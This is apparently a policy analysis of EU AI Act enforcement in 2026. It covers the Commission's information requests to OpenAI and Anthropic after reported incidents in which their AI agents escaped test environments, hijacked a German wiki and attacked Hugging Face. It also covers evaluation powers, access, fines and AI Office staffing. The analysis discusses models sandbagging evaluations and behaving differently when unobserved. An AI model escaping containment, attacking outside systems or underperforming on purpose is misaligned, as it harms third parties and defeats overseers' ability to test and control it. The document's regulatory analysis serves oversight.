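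On 9 November Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, 6 November. The Scientific Panel had contributed some of them. According to the European Commission, the companies had to report

- all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether the incidents had affected the EU;
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices.

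Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* adds that the Commission wanted to know which models had caused the incidents.

There may also have been an earlier round of requests. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported on 9 October that Brussels was demanding information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter also gave October as the date. Virkkunen's date is more reliable for the detailed questions, since she gave it on the record three days later.

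Both companies had reported incidents before this, as the Act requires. OpenAI had filed one report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although nobody had shown measurable harm. But Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not seem to know what their agents were doing.

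Patterns are hard to see in separate incident reports, because each report covers one case and near misses have no reporting deadline. A request for every breach of containment can fill that gap. The only known requests of this kind went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen had told the Scientific Panel about similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

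Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias that all the companies had answered the August safety questions by 9 November. OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the questions on the incidents by early December, and the Commission was assessing their replies. It has published neither set of answers.

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", though Punto Informatico called the requests an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

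### Can the Commission ask about a model in testing?

The Act does not cover research and development on a model before it reaches the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released. Some legal experts therefore believe that the Act does not apply to such cases, and the companies could argue the same.

A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as a case where this had happened. Covering escapes is a sensible aim for a safety law, but this reading stretches the text, because Article 55's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which is different from a model escaping.

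The Commission has a stronger basis for requests in the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic already have for the models they sell. Both companies have signed the Code, which requires them to manage risks during development and to protect their models against insider threats, including threats from the models themselves. If a company's containment failed for one model, the Commission can reasonably ask whether the same weakness affects its other models.

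It could also ask about the research model's origins. If it shared a pre-training run with a released product, the Commission could argue that the two count as one model under its guidelines, so the research model had been on the market all along. OpenAI would probably reply that an internal experiment is not a version of a product.

These problems are less serious for a request for information than for a fine. The Commission must explain why it needs the information to judge compliance, but it does not have to prove that the company broke the law.

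### Useful questions and evasive answers

The wording of the Commission's questions is not public, but a hypothetical request shows why wording matters. Suppose the AI Office is worried about how a model provider tests its agents and asks, "Do you have adequate safeguards to keep your models inside their test environments?" The provider will say yes and describe its policies. The Office would learn little from this answer and, because "adequate" is a matter of opinion, would find it very hard to show that the answer was misleading.

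A better request would read, "List every test since 1 March 2027 in which a model connected to a computer outside its test environment, whether or not it caused damage. For each, give the date, the model, the owner and location of the computer, and when and how you found out." This covers a fixed period and leaves the company little room to decide which cases are important enough to mention. It also asks for facts that someone else could check.

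The same approach works for the subjects of the August requests:

| Subject | Weak question | Useful question |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Do you protect your models against theft? | How many people and AI agents can copy the parameters, and what happened when you last tested whether an intruder could? |
| External evaluators | Do you work with external evaluators? | How many business days did each evaluator have, and which of their recommendations did you reject, and why? |
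| Monitoring | Do you monitor how customers use the model? | How many accounts did you block for attempted cyberattacks in the past six months, and how long after the first attempt? |

A company can answer a precise question exactly as the Office asked it and leave out a related problem. If the Office asks only about connections to outside computers, it won't hear about an agent that took over another team's machines inside the company. Each request should therefore end with an open question about anything else relevant to its stated purpose.

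Suppose the model-maker replies, "We have identified three significant incidents, none of which had a material impact in the EU." The company may have decided that other incidents were not "significant", or that a break-in at a European firm was not "material" because the agents stole nothing. The word "identified" matters most, because a company can identify only what it has looked for.

The Office should therefore ask how many tests the company ran and how many it checked. Suppose it ran 4,000 tests but kept complete network records for only 1,000, and found the three incidents among those. If the other 3,000 tests were similar, they would contain about nine more incidents, which the company's first answer, though true, left out. The actual number could be higher, or it could be lower if the company kept better records of its riskiest tests.

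Providers can also evade a question by describing a policy when asked about events, giving a percentage without the total, or referring to hundreds of attached pages without saying where the answer is. Some will cite trade secrets, but the AI Office has to keep these confidential, so secrecy alone is a poor reason for withholding information.

The best way to check a company's answer is to compare it with evidence the company does not control. For instance, if the Office asked OpenAI how long outside specialists had tested GPT-6 Astra for biological risks, it could compare the reply with SecureBio's disclosure that it had four days for testing. The owner of a computer that an AI agent attacked may have records of the attack, and a whistleblower can tell the Office which document to ask for.

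These methods work less well when a company does not know what its agents did. Even the threat of a large fine cannot make it supply facts it does not have, but the Office can ask why it kept no records and when it will start keeping them. If the information is still insufficient, the Commission can test the model.

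## Testing a model on the Commission's behalf, and the orders and fines that can follow

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a GPAI model itself or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for these evaluations and the rules for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission took comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final text on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

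### When the AI Office may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation:

- Compliance: the AI Office wants to know whether a provider meets its obligations, and the answers to its requests for information are insufficient.
- Systemic risk: the Office wants to investigate a risk at Union level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

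The Office can test any GPAI model on the compliance ground, but it must first ask for information. In the hypothetical case, the company kept complete network records for only 1,000 of its 4,000 agent tests. Another request would not produce the missing records, so the Office could reasonably find the information insufficient and run its own tests of how readily the company's agents try to leave a closed environment.

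The systemic-risk ground needs no earlier request, but it covers only models with systemic risk. The smaller invented model is below the compute threshold, so the Commission could not use this ground until it had designated the model as having systemic risk. This hardly matters in that example, because the developer has published the parameters and the Office can download them.

The Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. National governments can object there, but Article 92 does not require their consent. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March. If an evaluation were urgent, the Office would have to consult the Board between meetings.

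Before asking for access to a model, the Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This can save time if the Office does not yet know which versions of the model exist or where they run, but a provider could also use the dialogue to delay the request for access.

Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, though Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act's exclusion of research and development would be a bigger obstacle to a test than to a request for information. The Office would probably need the provider's agreement to test a model still in development.

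### What the Commission can demand

The Commission requests access by a formal decision. The decision must give the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. It must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. Depending on the aim of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for

- access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends a model questions and receives answers;
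- internal access;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, another name for its parameters;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The list is open-ended. Its main limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

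The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how many questions the model must answer per minute. A test with 100,000 questions takes almost seven days if the provider allows ten a minute, but less than two hours if it allows 1,000. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, so a provider cannot grant access and then slow the testers down.

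### Which test needs which access

A tester who can only send questions and read answers can still learn a good deal, but some questions need more:

| What the Office wants to know | Access it needs | Why less would not do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards on the product stop misuse? | API access to the version on sale | This is already the lowest level |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | API access to a version without refusals or filters | A refusal hides whether the model knows the answer |
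| Is the model underperforming on purpose? | Its full reasoning and, ideally, its internal activations | A deliberate failure can look like a real one |
| Could a thief retrain it for an attack? | The weights, or a service for retraining the model | The answers do not show how easily training removes the safeguards |
| Why did a safety filter fail? | Source code | Outside tests find the failure but not its cause |
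| Does the model behave differently when it believes nobody is watching? | The ability to change the system's state during a task | The testers must control what the model sees |
| Who could copy the weights? | Hosting infrastructure and staff-level accounts | The model's answers contain no evidence about this |

In 2025 METR ran into the problem described in the third row. It warned that its test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had lacked information it needed to interpret the results. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the consultation, quotes this warning. It also cites a paper by Charnock and colleagues, who found that outside evaluators usually work through an API and cannot examine a model's internals.

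Uuk asked the Commission to say explicitly that it can test a model both with and without its safety mitigations. The adopted text does not mention versions without mitigations, but it probably covers them, because the Commission can ask for whatever access a developer's own safety staff have, and those staff normally work with such versions.

The weights are the most disputed item. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that regulators cannot tell developers to guard their weights closely and then make them hand the weights to outsiders. It warned that governments with weaker security or hostile intentions might make the same demand. BSA thinks controlled API access, joint testing or a secure environment on the developer's side would be enough.

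BSA is right that copying weights is dangerous, but testers can examine them without taking them away. The Commission sets the conditions of access, so it could have its experts work on the provider's own machines and leave with only their results. That would answer most of the security objection and still allow tests that an ordinary API rules out. BSA also saw no added value in source code. That is probably true for a test of what a model knows about viruses, but an investigator trying to learn why an agent escaped from its test environment may well need to read the code that was supposed to contain it.

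BSA was also worried about the word "modify", because it could allow officials to change how a live model behaves. The obvious precaution is to test a separate copy that no customer depends on. The adopted text does not require this, so each access decision should require it.

### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this power because a provider that could watch the test might adapt the model's behaviour to it.

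Industry groups opposed it. BSA pointed out that, without logs, a provider cannot check that the testers used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe, another industry association, added in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), that logs help providers meet the Act's cybersecurity duty and that other laws may require them.

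One of the summer 2026 incidents supports the industry's side of this argument. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), Anthropic's model reached the real internet because its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment that was meant to be simulated. Experts working for the Commission could make the same mistake. If the provider had switched off all its logs, nobody at the company would notice the model attacking a third party's server, and investigators would have little evidence for reconstructing the attack.

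The phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves room for a compromise. The provider could stop recording the questions and answers but keep recording which outside computers the model contacts. It could also store full logs under seal, with a third party holding the key.

### Choosing the experts

The Commission can let its own staff do the testing or appoint independent experts. It has three ways to find them:

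1. It publishes a call for expressions of interest, with selection criteria. It can use such a call to build a standing list and later pick experts from the list without another selection.
2. It appoints members of the Scientific Panel directly.
3. It uses a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

Direct appointment is probably the quickest way to respond to an emergency. A standing list takes longer to set up but can include specialists the panel lacks. Procurement suits organisations with their own laboratories or test software, such as the contractors who build tests for the AI Office.

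CCIA Europe objected to the Commission appointing panel members to evaluate models, arguing that the Act does not give the panel that task. This legal argument is weak, because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The association's concern about impartiality is better founded. Members who drafted an alert about a model have already taken a position on it, so they should not test whether they were right. The panel has 60 members, so the Commission can usually choose someone else.

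All experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or GPAI models. To judge this, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has been appointed before to evaluate models for the Commission. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, going back at least 12 months. Experts must file a declaration of interests, as members of the Scientific Panel do, and remain independent throughout their appointment.

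### An expert with a recent contract

Suppose the Commission wants a virologist to test the model-maker's larger model in February 2028. Her red-teaming contract with the same company ended in June 2027, eight months earlier. This is within the 12 months, so the Commission must take the contract into account when deciding whether she is independent, but the regulation does not disqualify her automatically.

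The decision should depend on the details of the contract. If she spent two weeks on an older model and earned 3% of her income that year from it, the Commission could reasonably appoint her. If the work took most of a year, the Commission should find someone else. It should also do so if she tested the larger model before its release, because she would be checking her own findings.

If the contract had ended 14 months earlier, the Commission would not have had to consider it but could have, because 12 months is only a minimum. The Commission would probably have known about the contract, because her declaration follows the same rules as panel members' declarations, which go back five years.

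Uuk proposed firmer limits that would tighten over time. Until 2 August 2028, past work for a provider would not restrict an expert, because so few people are qualified and many of them work in industry. After that date, any relationship with a provider in the previous 12 months that created a conflict of interest would automatically exclude the expert. The virologist could therefore serve in February 2028, but not in February 2029 with the same eight-month gap. The European Medicines Agency, which Uuk uses as a comparison, bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

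The Commission's case-by-case approach makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but its weak point is the lack of a waiting period after an evaluation. Uuk also wanted experts to stay away from GPAI providers for 12 months afterwards, a rule the adopted text doesn't include. The virologist could therefore sign a new contract with the model-maker days after finishing her report, and the hope of getting that contract may influence her more than a job that ended eight months ago.

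If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on its behalf in spring 2027, it would first have to consider that SecureBio had already tested the model for OpenAI.

### What changed after the consultation

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the March draft at length, and the responses describe other parts of it. The main differences are as follows:

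| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | Open list, including weights and staff-level access | The same kinds of access, but appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Experts' contracts | With the provider, over 12 months | With that provider or any other, over at least 12 months |
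| Experts' interests | No declaration | Declaration required |
| Objecting to an expert | No formal procedure | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Interim measures | Possible before proceedings open | Unchanged |
| Replying to preliminary findings | At least 14 days, 50 pages | At least 21 days, 50 pages |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By decision, with examples of valid reasons |

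Companies gained time and a limited say over the appointment of experts. The Commission may end an appointment if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, so a well-founded suspicion would not be enough. CCIA Europe had also asked the Commission not to let one expert examine several competing companies, in case trade secrets leaked between them. The Commission must now consider an expert's previous appointments, but it can still use the same expert repeatedly.

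The Future of Life Institute got broader checks on experts' contracts and the declaration of interests. The Commission can also dismiss an expert if a change in their circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, though Uuk had wanted dismissal to be compulsory.

The Commission did not adopt several other proposals. BSA wanted the structured dialogue to be compulsory before any request for access. It also wanted the Commission to limit infrastructure access to computers that the provider owns or controls, because many models run on other companies' clouds and an open model may run in thousands of places unknown to its developer. The adopted text does not address this practical objection. A provider cannot give access to someone else's data centre, so the Commission will have to specify in each decision which computers it means.

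AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, complained that a provider could not contest the terms of access before it had to comply. It said this might conflict with the right to an effective remedy under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The adopted regulation still has no separate procedure for contesting the terms beforehand, although a provider can ask for more time and challenge a decision in court.

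The adopted text leaves out four things Uuk asked for: a duty to publish summaries of evaluations, a chance for researchers and civil society to submit evidence, explicit protection for the identity of companies that complain, and evaluation periods that match a model's complexity. The Commission can still choose to publish a summary or allow enough time. The lack of a publication duty matters most, because outsiders may never learn that the Office tested a model or whether it found anything wrong.

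### Orders and binding commitments

After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, as Christoph explains. Before ordering any of these measures, the Office may hold another structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action.

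Suppose the evaluation of the larger model confirms that a red team can get dangerous laboratory advice in 5 of 50 attempts. The model-maker offers to install a new filter, limit biology questions to vetted customers and report its failure rate every month. The Commission could accept the offer and close the matter within weeks, while a contested order might take much longer.

Commitments are only as good as their wording. "Improve our biological safeguards" would be almost impossible to enforce. A commitment to bring the success rate below 1% gives both sides something to measure, but proving it takes more than another 50 attempts. A safeguard that still failed 5% of the time would get through 50 attempts without a failure about once in 13 tries:

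0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

With 300 attempts and no failures, the Commission could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

Withdrawing a model works well only if it runs on the provider's own servers, and it also affects every business that depends on the model. The Lyon firm's recruitment tool, for example, would stop working even though nobody had found a fault in it.

### Acting before the investigation is finished

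In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures against a provider if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must first make a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, but the regulation does not limit them to that, so the Commission could also order something milder, such as switching off one dangerous function.

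CCIA Europe argued that this power is unlawful. It said that the Act and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance provide for such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers that the law does not contain. If the power stayed, the association wanted providers to have a right to be heard before it was used. The Commission kept the power and did not add that right to the provision.

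The legal objection is serious. Article 93 already allows the Commission to take a model off the market, but the regulation would let it do so on a provisional finding, and the Act authorised the Commission only to lay down detailed arrangements and safeguards for its procedures. A company facing an interim order would almost certainly raise this in court, and the order might fail when the Commission most needed it. Uuk defended the power, arguing that harm from a faulty model can spread quickly to many businesses and users. That is a good reason to have the power, but it does not settle whether the Commission could create it through this regulation.

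Another difficulty is that the regulation allows interim measures "before opening proceedings" but does not mention them afterwards. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to remove it, but the Commission kept it. On a literal reading, the Commission must decide whether it needs an urgent order before it formally opens a case, even though it may learn of the greatest dangers later. After opening a case, it could still use Article 93.

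### Proceedings and the right to reply

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine, but it can request information, evaluate a model or require changes without opening them. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. A provider can request an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline.

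The reply is limited to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words in total. Evidence can go into annexes, which do not count towards the limit if they are proportionate and contain no further argument. This should be enough for most cases. The lack of an oral hearing is a greater disadvantage. BSA pointed out that companies in EU competition cases can ask for a hearing, which an independent officer oversees. In a dispute over whether a model failed a test or only misinterpreted it, an hour of questions between the two sides' experts might clear up more than a longer written reply.

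The provider can see the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full documents, and they may not pass on what they read.

These rules matter if the Commission compares companies, for example by citing a competitor's Model Report to show that the model-maker set its biological risk tier too high. The model-maker would receive a redacted copy, and its outside experts could read the whole report, perhaps only in a room at the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from those experts, if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the document's value to the defence.

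The same arrangement could work for the AI Office's secret tests. An outside expert acting for the company could check the questions for mistakes without the company's engineers seeing them. However, the right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, so the Commission might refuse to treat a test as part of the file.

### Time limits and the courts

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is ongoing, the period starts when the conduct ends. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

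Suppose the model-maker sells its model without an adequate risk assessment until 1 September 2028. The Commission would normally have until 1 September 2033 to fine it. If the Commission sends a request for information on 1 March 2030 and does nothing more, the deadline moves to 1 March 2035. Further steps can extend it, but not beyond 1 September 2038. CCIA Europe wanted such steps to pause the period instead of restarting it. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

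A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU courts, normally within two months. A decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it, so a provider that objects to giving access may have to give it anyway. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for a misleading answer to a request for information.

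| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount can be much more than 3% of turnover. For the company with a turnover of €300 million, it is 5%. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He notes that the 3% ceiling is lower than those in the Digital Services Act (6%) and the EU's data protection law (4%).

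The reference year can matter a great deal for companies that grow as fast as AI developers. Suppose a provider's turnover rises from €5 billion in 2027 to €20 billion in 2028. If the Commission counts back from the date of its decision, as it does in competition cases, it could fine the provider up to €150 million in December 2028 and up to €600 million in January 2029.

These amounts are maximums, and the Commission can impose far smaller fines. If a company were determined to withhold its model's weights, a single fine would punish the refusal but would not get the Commission access. Daily penalties would put more pressure on the company. Both the Act and the regulation mention periodic penalty payments for GPAI providers, but Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft specified when the Commission can impose them or how high they can be. The adopted text does not specify this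 either.

### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, any order under Article 93 or any fine on a GPAI provider. It may have started an evaluation without saying so. With OpenAI and Anthropic, it had gone no further than requesting information. KultureGeek reported that each company had received two requests, and that the Commission had their answers on 24 November.

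If the Commission opens proceedings over the summer's incidents, it will have to decide whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Bloomberg's sources described how the Commission might avoid that question by treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. No court has tested this theory, though KultureGeek pointed out that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models as well as from their use.

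Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in an open letter to support the Commission's full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them in the letter, which Uuk's newsletter summarised in November. The letter's strongest argument is that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers say about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check those claims.

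Four months without an evaluation or a fine is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph recalls that it opened its first Digital Services Act case, against X, within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms. He also recalls that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it would be moving at a similar pace.

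In those two cases, an evaluation could show whether the companies' current agents still try to break out and whether the new barriers hold, which the companies' written answers cannot establish on their own. An evaluation could not recover records that the companies never kept.

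## Whether the AI Office has the staff, money and independence for the work

If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, a few dozen people at the AI Office will have to prepare both cases while still supervising every other GPAI provider. They may be too few. They also work for the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States, and the US president objects to EU penalties on American companies.

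### How many people do the work

In July 2026, days before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. Two of the teams, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance, do most of the supervision.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| AI Safety | 38 |
| Regulation and Compliance | 34 |
| The other four teams | 73 |
| Extra staff that the Commission wants for 2027 | 38 |

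Other counts differ slightly. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen told Parliament the AI Safety unit had more than 40 staff, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She probably counted only one of the two teams, since her figure is close to the size of either.

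Together the two teams have 72 people, half of the AI Office's staff, but they don't spend all their time on GPAI models. Regulation and Compliance also works on the rest of the Act, and since July the Office has had to supervise many AI systems as well. Christoph warned in May that supervising these systems would worsen the staff shortage.

Pour Demain, one of the policy organisations that wrote to EU leaders in support of the Commission's powers, recommends at least 160 staff for GPAI supervision alone by 2030. Christoph relays this figure without the calculation behind it, so it is best treated as a rough indication of scale. It is more than twice the present size of the two teams. If the Commission got all 38 extra people and assigned them to these teams, the teams would have 110 staff and would need another 50 over the following three years to reach 160.

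The UK's AI Security Institute, which started with £100 million, can put nearly all its effort into research and testing because it has no power to fine companies. At the AI Office, almost half of the 72 supervisors are on the team that handles legal cases. The closest comparison inside the Commission is the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which, according to Christoph, had more staff to draw on and years of experience with EU competition cases.

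### The 2027 budget

The Commission told Soares that it needs the 38 extra people to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". Whether it gets them depends on the 2027 EU budget, which Parliament and the Council of the EU decide together.

In its September position, *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026), the Council of the EU accepted the Commission's proposed administrative spending almost unchanged but expected staffing across the EU institutions to stay stable. The Commission could meet that expectation and still add staff to the AI Office by taking posts from other departments.

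The Council also wanted to cut €55 million from the commitments the Commission had proposed for the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for the AI Office's technical contractors. This reduction is about six times the value of the AI safety tender, but the Council set it for the programme as a whole.

Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's 2027 budget on 11 November. According to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026), the deal allows €199.7 billion in new commitments, 2.2% more than in 2026, and Parliament was due to vote on it in late November. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the AI Office would get its 38 people.

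A favourable answer would settle the matter for only one year. The EU's next long-term budget runs from 2028 to 2034, and the AI Office will have to compete for specialists with other EU bodies that also lack them. In its proposal for that budget, the Commission calls for 2,500 more ICT specialists across the EU authorities and reports a particular shortage of experts in IT security and AI, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. The Commission also says that an earlier 5% staff cut has limited its ability to respond to new duties and crises.

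### Recruiting specialists

The AI Office began recruiting before it had the money. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 jobs during 2027, mainly in the two supervisory teams. The number is close to 38, so these are probably the same posts. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the budget.

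There are four kinds of job. Technology specialists will build and run evaluations and join the teams that investigate possible infringements. Legal officers will work on the same cases. They need a master's degree in law and at least two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's in law and at least three years'. Operations specialists will track companies' answers and notice missed deadlines, which matters when more than 30 companies have to answer questions at once. Paralegals will manage the files.

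The European Commission wants technical staff who know how to train large models, test them for dangerous abilities, study their internal workings, protect their parameters from theft or forecast their progress. It also wants specialists in each of the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess. These specialists would fill a gap, because cybersecurity is a particularly common background among the AI Safety unit's technical staff, and knowledge of software flaws is of little help in judging a test about growing viruses.

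Successful applicants get a one-year contract in Brussels, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. They must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard multiple-choice test. The Commission keeps applicants in a database and searches it for people to interview whenever a post becomes free. It may lose specialists who have offers from AI companies and don't want to wait.

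Pay is another obstacle. The EU's general employment rules for contract staff apply to these jobs, so the AI Office cannot simply raise its offer to match a developer's, and developers can add company shares to an already high salary. Despite the lower pay, the Office may appeal to researchers who want to know how dangerous the most capable models are, because its staff can read competing developers' confidential reports side by side, which they could not do at any company.

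Legal cases can outlast the six years a specialist is allowed to stay. Suppose a specialist joins in March 2027 and works on a case about conduct that ends in September 2028. She has to leave by March 2033, but the Commission may have until September 2033 to impose a fine, or as late as 2038 if it takes further steps in between. By then, the person who best understands the technical evidence could be working for the company's lawyers. A few permanent technical posts would reduce this risk.

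The citizenship rule also excludes many experts whom the Office already consults. Eleven members of the Scientific Panel are nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area, and they could not apply for jobs at the Office unless they also had EU citizenship. American and British specialists in particular can contribute to its work mainly through the panel and the contracts.

### Can a small team judge the most capable models?

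The AI Office can check a developer's work without repeating all of it. An experienced reader can see that a test lasted only four days, or that a company has not explained its safety margin, without running the model. Once the contractors have built a test, a few engineers can run it on many models. A team of 38 can do this kind of work well if its members have the right skills.

They cannot do it for every model at the same time. Suppose that 40 Model Reports and updates reach the Office in a year, and that four people need three weeks to examine each one properly:

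40 reports × 4 people × 3 weeks = 480 working weeks

At 44 working weeks a year, that takes about 11 people full-time, or more than a quarter of the AI Safety team. The rest of the team has to follow up incidents, supervise the contractors, develop standards for external evaluators, answer the Scientific Panel and test models. If the Office examined only the ten most capable models this closely, with two reports each, it would need between five and six people.

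This is why Touzet argued for concentrating on the few providers that develop the most capable models. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological weapons and loss of control merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. She was speaking in July, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, which many people would now count as a warning about loss of control. Biological risks remain the harder case because the first warning a supervisor gets may be an outbreak.

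A smaller provider has less reason to write a good report if it knows the Office will concentrate on others and not read its own closely. Such a provider might also be the one to train a highly capable model with little compute. The Office could reduce this problem by picking a few of the remaining reports at random each year and examining them just as thoroughly.

Outside help makes up for some of the missing staff, but few people can provide it. Christoph thinks independent evaluators for the most advanced models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff. If the Office hired biologists away from one of its CBRN contractors, it would add to its own staff but weaken the contractor. The Office also needs enough expertise to notice when a contractor's test is poor, so some of the new jobs should go to people who can check outside work, even if that leaves fewer people to produce tests.

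Several governments want the EU to have more of this capacity. In November, before the European Council's first meeting devoted to AI, Finland and Estonia called for the EU to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently and for EU-wide measures for serious incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which relays a report by Politico. In October, Hungary had proposed an EU team of independent evaluators with security clearance and a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model.

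The same governments decide half of the EU budget. In September, as members of the Council, they had asked for stable staffing and less money for the Digital Europe Programme. Hungary had not chosen its national authority under the Act when it proposed the network. The incidents may have changed some minds since then, but a call for independent capacity will have little effect until someone funds the evaluators.

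There is little direct evidence yet of how well the Office judges models, because it has not announced an evaluation. Its assessment of the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first serious test.

### What the Commission's own advisers recommend

On 16 November 2026 two of the Commission's advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement on AI, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The Commission called a joint statement by the two groups an unusual step, according to *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by DG Humana, an institute on human dignity and technology.

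The advisers argue that AI is exceptional in the speed of its development and in how much of life it affects, and that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. DG Humana counts four recommendations:

- keep the existing rules strong;
- match the pace of development and deployment to the danger;
- build an independent capacity to evaluate models;
- build a system for safety in which people keep learning from experience.

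On the first point, the advisers want the EU to enforce the AI Act effectively and to stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures". They do not name the source of the pressure, but the US president had attacked an EU fine four months earlier, and most readers in Brussels will have understood them to mean the United States.

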